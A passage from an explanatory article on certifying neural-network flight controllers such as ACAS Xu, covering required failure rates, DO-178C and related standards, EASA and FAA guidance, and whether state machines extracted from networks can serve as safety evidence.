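Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In 150 million encounters of this second type, no near collision occurred with the aircraft carrying the system flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964.

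It isn't clear how much of this the compression caused. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks, not the original table, and a perfect copy of an unsafe table would be just as unsafe. They also studied an early prototype, so their results don't show that later versions have the same faults.

Bak and Tran's proof covers a stand-in that rounds its inputs, not the original system. They point out that the original could still be unsafe when the stand-in is safe. They suggest that certification might be easier if the system on the aircraft also rounded its inputs. The proof would then apply to that system, and the rounding usually reduces performance only slightly.

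### The failure rates that regulators demand

US and European rules for large aeroplanes require the probability of a failure to fall as its consequences get worse. The guidance that accompanies section 25.1309 of those rules gives the rates below. The last column applies the 3/n rule, which gives the failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Usual design assurance level | Failure-free hours needed |
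|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |

A hundred simulators running day and night could complete 300,000 hours in about four months, so testing can demonstrate the rate for major failures if the simulated flights resemble real ones. Demonstrating the rate for catastrophic failures would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years of flight, which testing can't come close to. A batch of 1.5 million ACAS Xu encounters with no near collisions would only show that the rate is below about 2 per million encounters, which isn't directly comparable to a rate per flight hour.

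Conventional software doesn't have to pass such a test either. Regulators assign it a design assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. They don't calculate a failure rate for the code. This makes sense if engineers can trace every line to a requirement, but nobody can do that for a trained weight. Designers usually describe a learned component's performance statistically, which makes it possible to see the gap between the required failure rate and the measured one.

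An abstraction could in principle close this gap, because a proof covers rare cases as well as common ones. But the proof would have to hold for the controller being certified, not just for the abstraction.

### What an analysis model would have to show

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a recurrent autopilot network always changes the mode display when it stops obeying the selected climb rate. The manufacturer extracts a state machine from the network, searches it for violations and finds none. A regulator could reasonably ask for four more things.

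The finite-state machine has to be conservative, meaning that it over-approximates the closed loop. This requires a proof that the machine simulates the closed loop, and 99.9% fidelity is not enough. If the claim is quantitative, the maker also has to subtract the machine's error from the safety margin.

The proof has to hold over the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For this autopilot, that includes every speed, every value the network's memory can have, and any pilot input at any moment. If the proof covers less, the maker has to restrict the aircraft to the proven range, or add a monitor that detects when the aircraft leaves that range and hands control to another system. The ACAS Xu proof would need such a monitor at 1,000 feet per second.

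The analysed network also has to match the installed one. Developers train networks on powerful computers, but the avionics that run them use different hardware and software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this can introduce subtle discrepancies. A recurrent network can amplify these discrepancies, because a tiny rounding error near a switch between modes can change its later behaviour.

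Finally, the maker has to justify trusting its tools. DO-330, the aviation standard for tool qualification, has five levels. For software at design assurance level A, a tool that could introduce an error into the flight software must meet the strictest of these. A tool that could only fail to detect an error must meet the fourth or fifth, depending on which other checks its output replaces. An extraction tool would therefore face much stricter requirements if the state machine it produced were part of the flight software than if it were used only to verify that software.

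Independent checking can reduce this work. If a separate verifier proves that the extracted machine is conservative, an error in the extraction program can't make the conclusion wrong, and only the verifier needs qualification. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Bak and Tran note that floating-point errors can make some neural-network verifiers unsound, so the verifier itself still needs scrutiny.

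### What the standards accept in late 2026

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and US and European regulators both recognize it as a means of compliance (Bezzecchi et al.). It requires engineers to trace code to requirements and to measure how much of the code's structure their tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Thousands of the network's linear regions could remain untested. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) call some conflicts between traditional assurance and machine learning fundamental.

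DO-333, one of two supplements to DO-178C that deal with models, lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests if three conditions hold: the notation has a precise mathematical meaning, the method is sound (it never reports that a property is true when it might be false), and the engineers justify their assumptions. An extracted state machine easily meets the first condition, but most extraction methods fail the second because they can lose transitions. Even with a sound proof, engineers must still run some tests of the finished software on its target hardware.

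DO-331 covers model-based development, in which a model expresses the requirements or the design and developers write or generate the code from it. An extracted machine fits neither role because it describes a network that has already been trained. It would fit if engineers adopted the machine as the design and generated the flight software from it.

Newer documents deal with machine learning directly:

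| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it could mean for an extracted machine |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, DO-330, DO-331 and DO-333 | Published in 2011 and recognized by regulators | Possible evidence under DO-333, with a proof that it is conservative |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | Can help explain a network |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, published in June 2026 | Extends the guidance to reinforcement learning |
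| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed rules, published in November 2025 | Sets general requirements for trustworthy AI |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft standard | Excludes reinforcement learning and levels A and B |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, published in 2024 | Leaves the evidence to each project |

None of these appears to accept an extracted machine on its own as proof that a network is safe.

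EASA's concept paper comes closest to mentioning an abstracted or surrogate model. It requires that developers and users can understand a network's output to an appropriate extent, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list rule extraction among the techniques that may help explain the output. For verification, EASA's paper calls for quantified limits on how much worse the network could perform on new data, along with tests of its robustness. At first, EASA will accept only learned components below levels A and B that were trained offline on labelled examples.

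EASA (2026) announced that the draft Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may not be present during the operation, and took comments on the draft until August 12. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

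EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly developing the standard ED-324, which SAE numbers ARP6983. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, explains that its developers want regulators to endorse it as a means of compliance. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later listed a target of December 31, 2026. According to the committee's slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. Most of the controllers in earlier sections were trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish a report by mid-2027 on what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning.

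The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, and applicants then agree on the evidence case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation with a compact neural network, which is a surrogate like those built for ACAS Xu. The FAA approved the method of compliance at level D for this function, which only advises the pilot. Collins had to supply details of the training data, the network and its test results, even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

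### Mode awareness as a legal requirement

The rules for large aeroplanes already cover mode confusion, whatever software the autopilot uses. Section 25.1329 requires designers to minimize crew errors and confusion about the flight guidance system. The system must indicate its current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions, and the position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication. On the MD-88, the only sign that altitude capture had disarmed was that a word disappeared. Under today's rule, a designer would have to consider whether a crew could reasonably be expected to notice that.

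Section 25.1302 covers the crew's equipment more generally. The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. This wording may be more useful for learned controllers because it applies to behaviour whether or not anyone calls it a mode. In the invented climb controller, nobody had named the "protection" state, so an engineer who checked the display against the official list of modes would find nothing missing. But the network ignores a new climb rate in that state, which is operationally relevant.

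Manufacturers can support a claim under 25.1302 with design descriptions, analysis, simulator sessions with pilots, and tests. A mode-confusion study like the one on flight guidance would count as analysis, and the simulator team could use it to choose which sequences to try. The committee left human factors out of the first issue of ED-324, the machine-learning standard, and EUROCAE is still drafting a separate report on them. EASA includes the human role in its own framework and warns that putting a person in the loop isn't enough.

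### Evidence from a model or from the network

There is a good case for using abstractions as part of the certification argument. Testing can't demonstrate the failure rates required for levels A and B, and DO-333 already accepts formal analysis of conventional software. EASA & Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Rejecting all stand-ins would also be unrealistic, because even a simulator test of the actual network depends on models of the aircraft, the weather and the pilot.

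The opposing view is that evidence must concern the network deployed in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a related concern about ED-324, which it thinks emphasizes the development process over the evaluation of the deployed artifact. The FAA wants evidence about the artifact's precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input, and behaviour inside and outside its intended domain. Its concern wasn't about extracted state machines, but it applies to them too, because a manufacturer could extract a very clean one from a training copy of a network and learn little about the version in the aircraft.

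Much of this disagreement disappears if the manufacturer proves, from the installed weights and arithmetic, that the finite-state machine allows everything the network can do. Such a proof is evidence about the deployed network, whereas a fidelity score describes only the tested inputs. The FAA's position seems right for fidelity scores and needlessly strict for proofs, although nobody can yet supply such a proof for a recurrent autopilot of realistic size.

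Without that proof, a maker can still use the machine to suggest test flights, find possible hidden modes and help engineers explain what the network does. The maker would then submit replays on the installed network to the regulator as evidence, not the fact that a search of the machine found nothing.

The other option is to install something easier to analyse, such as the extracted controller itself or a network with a rounding step in front of it, and accept any loss of performance.
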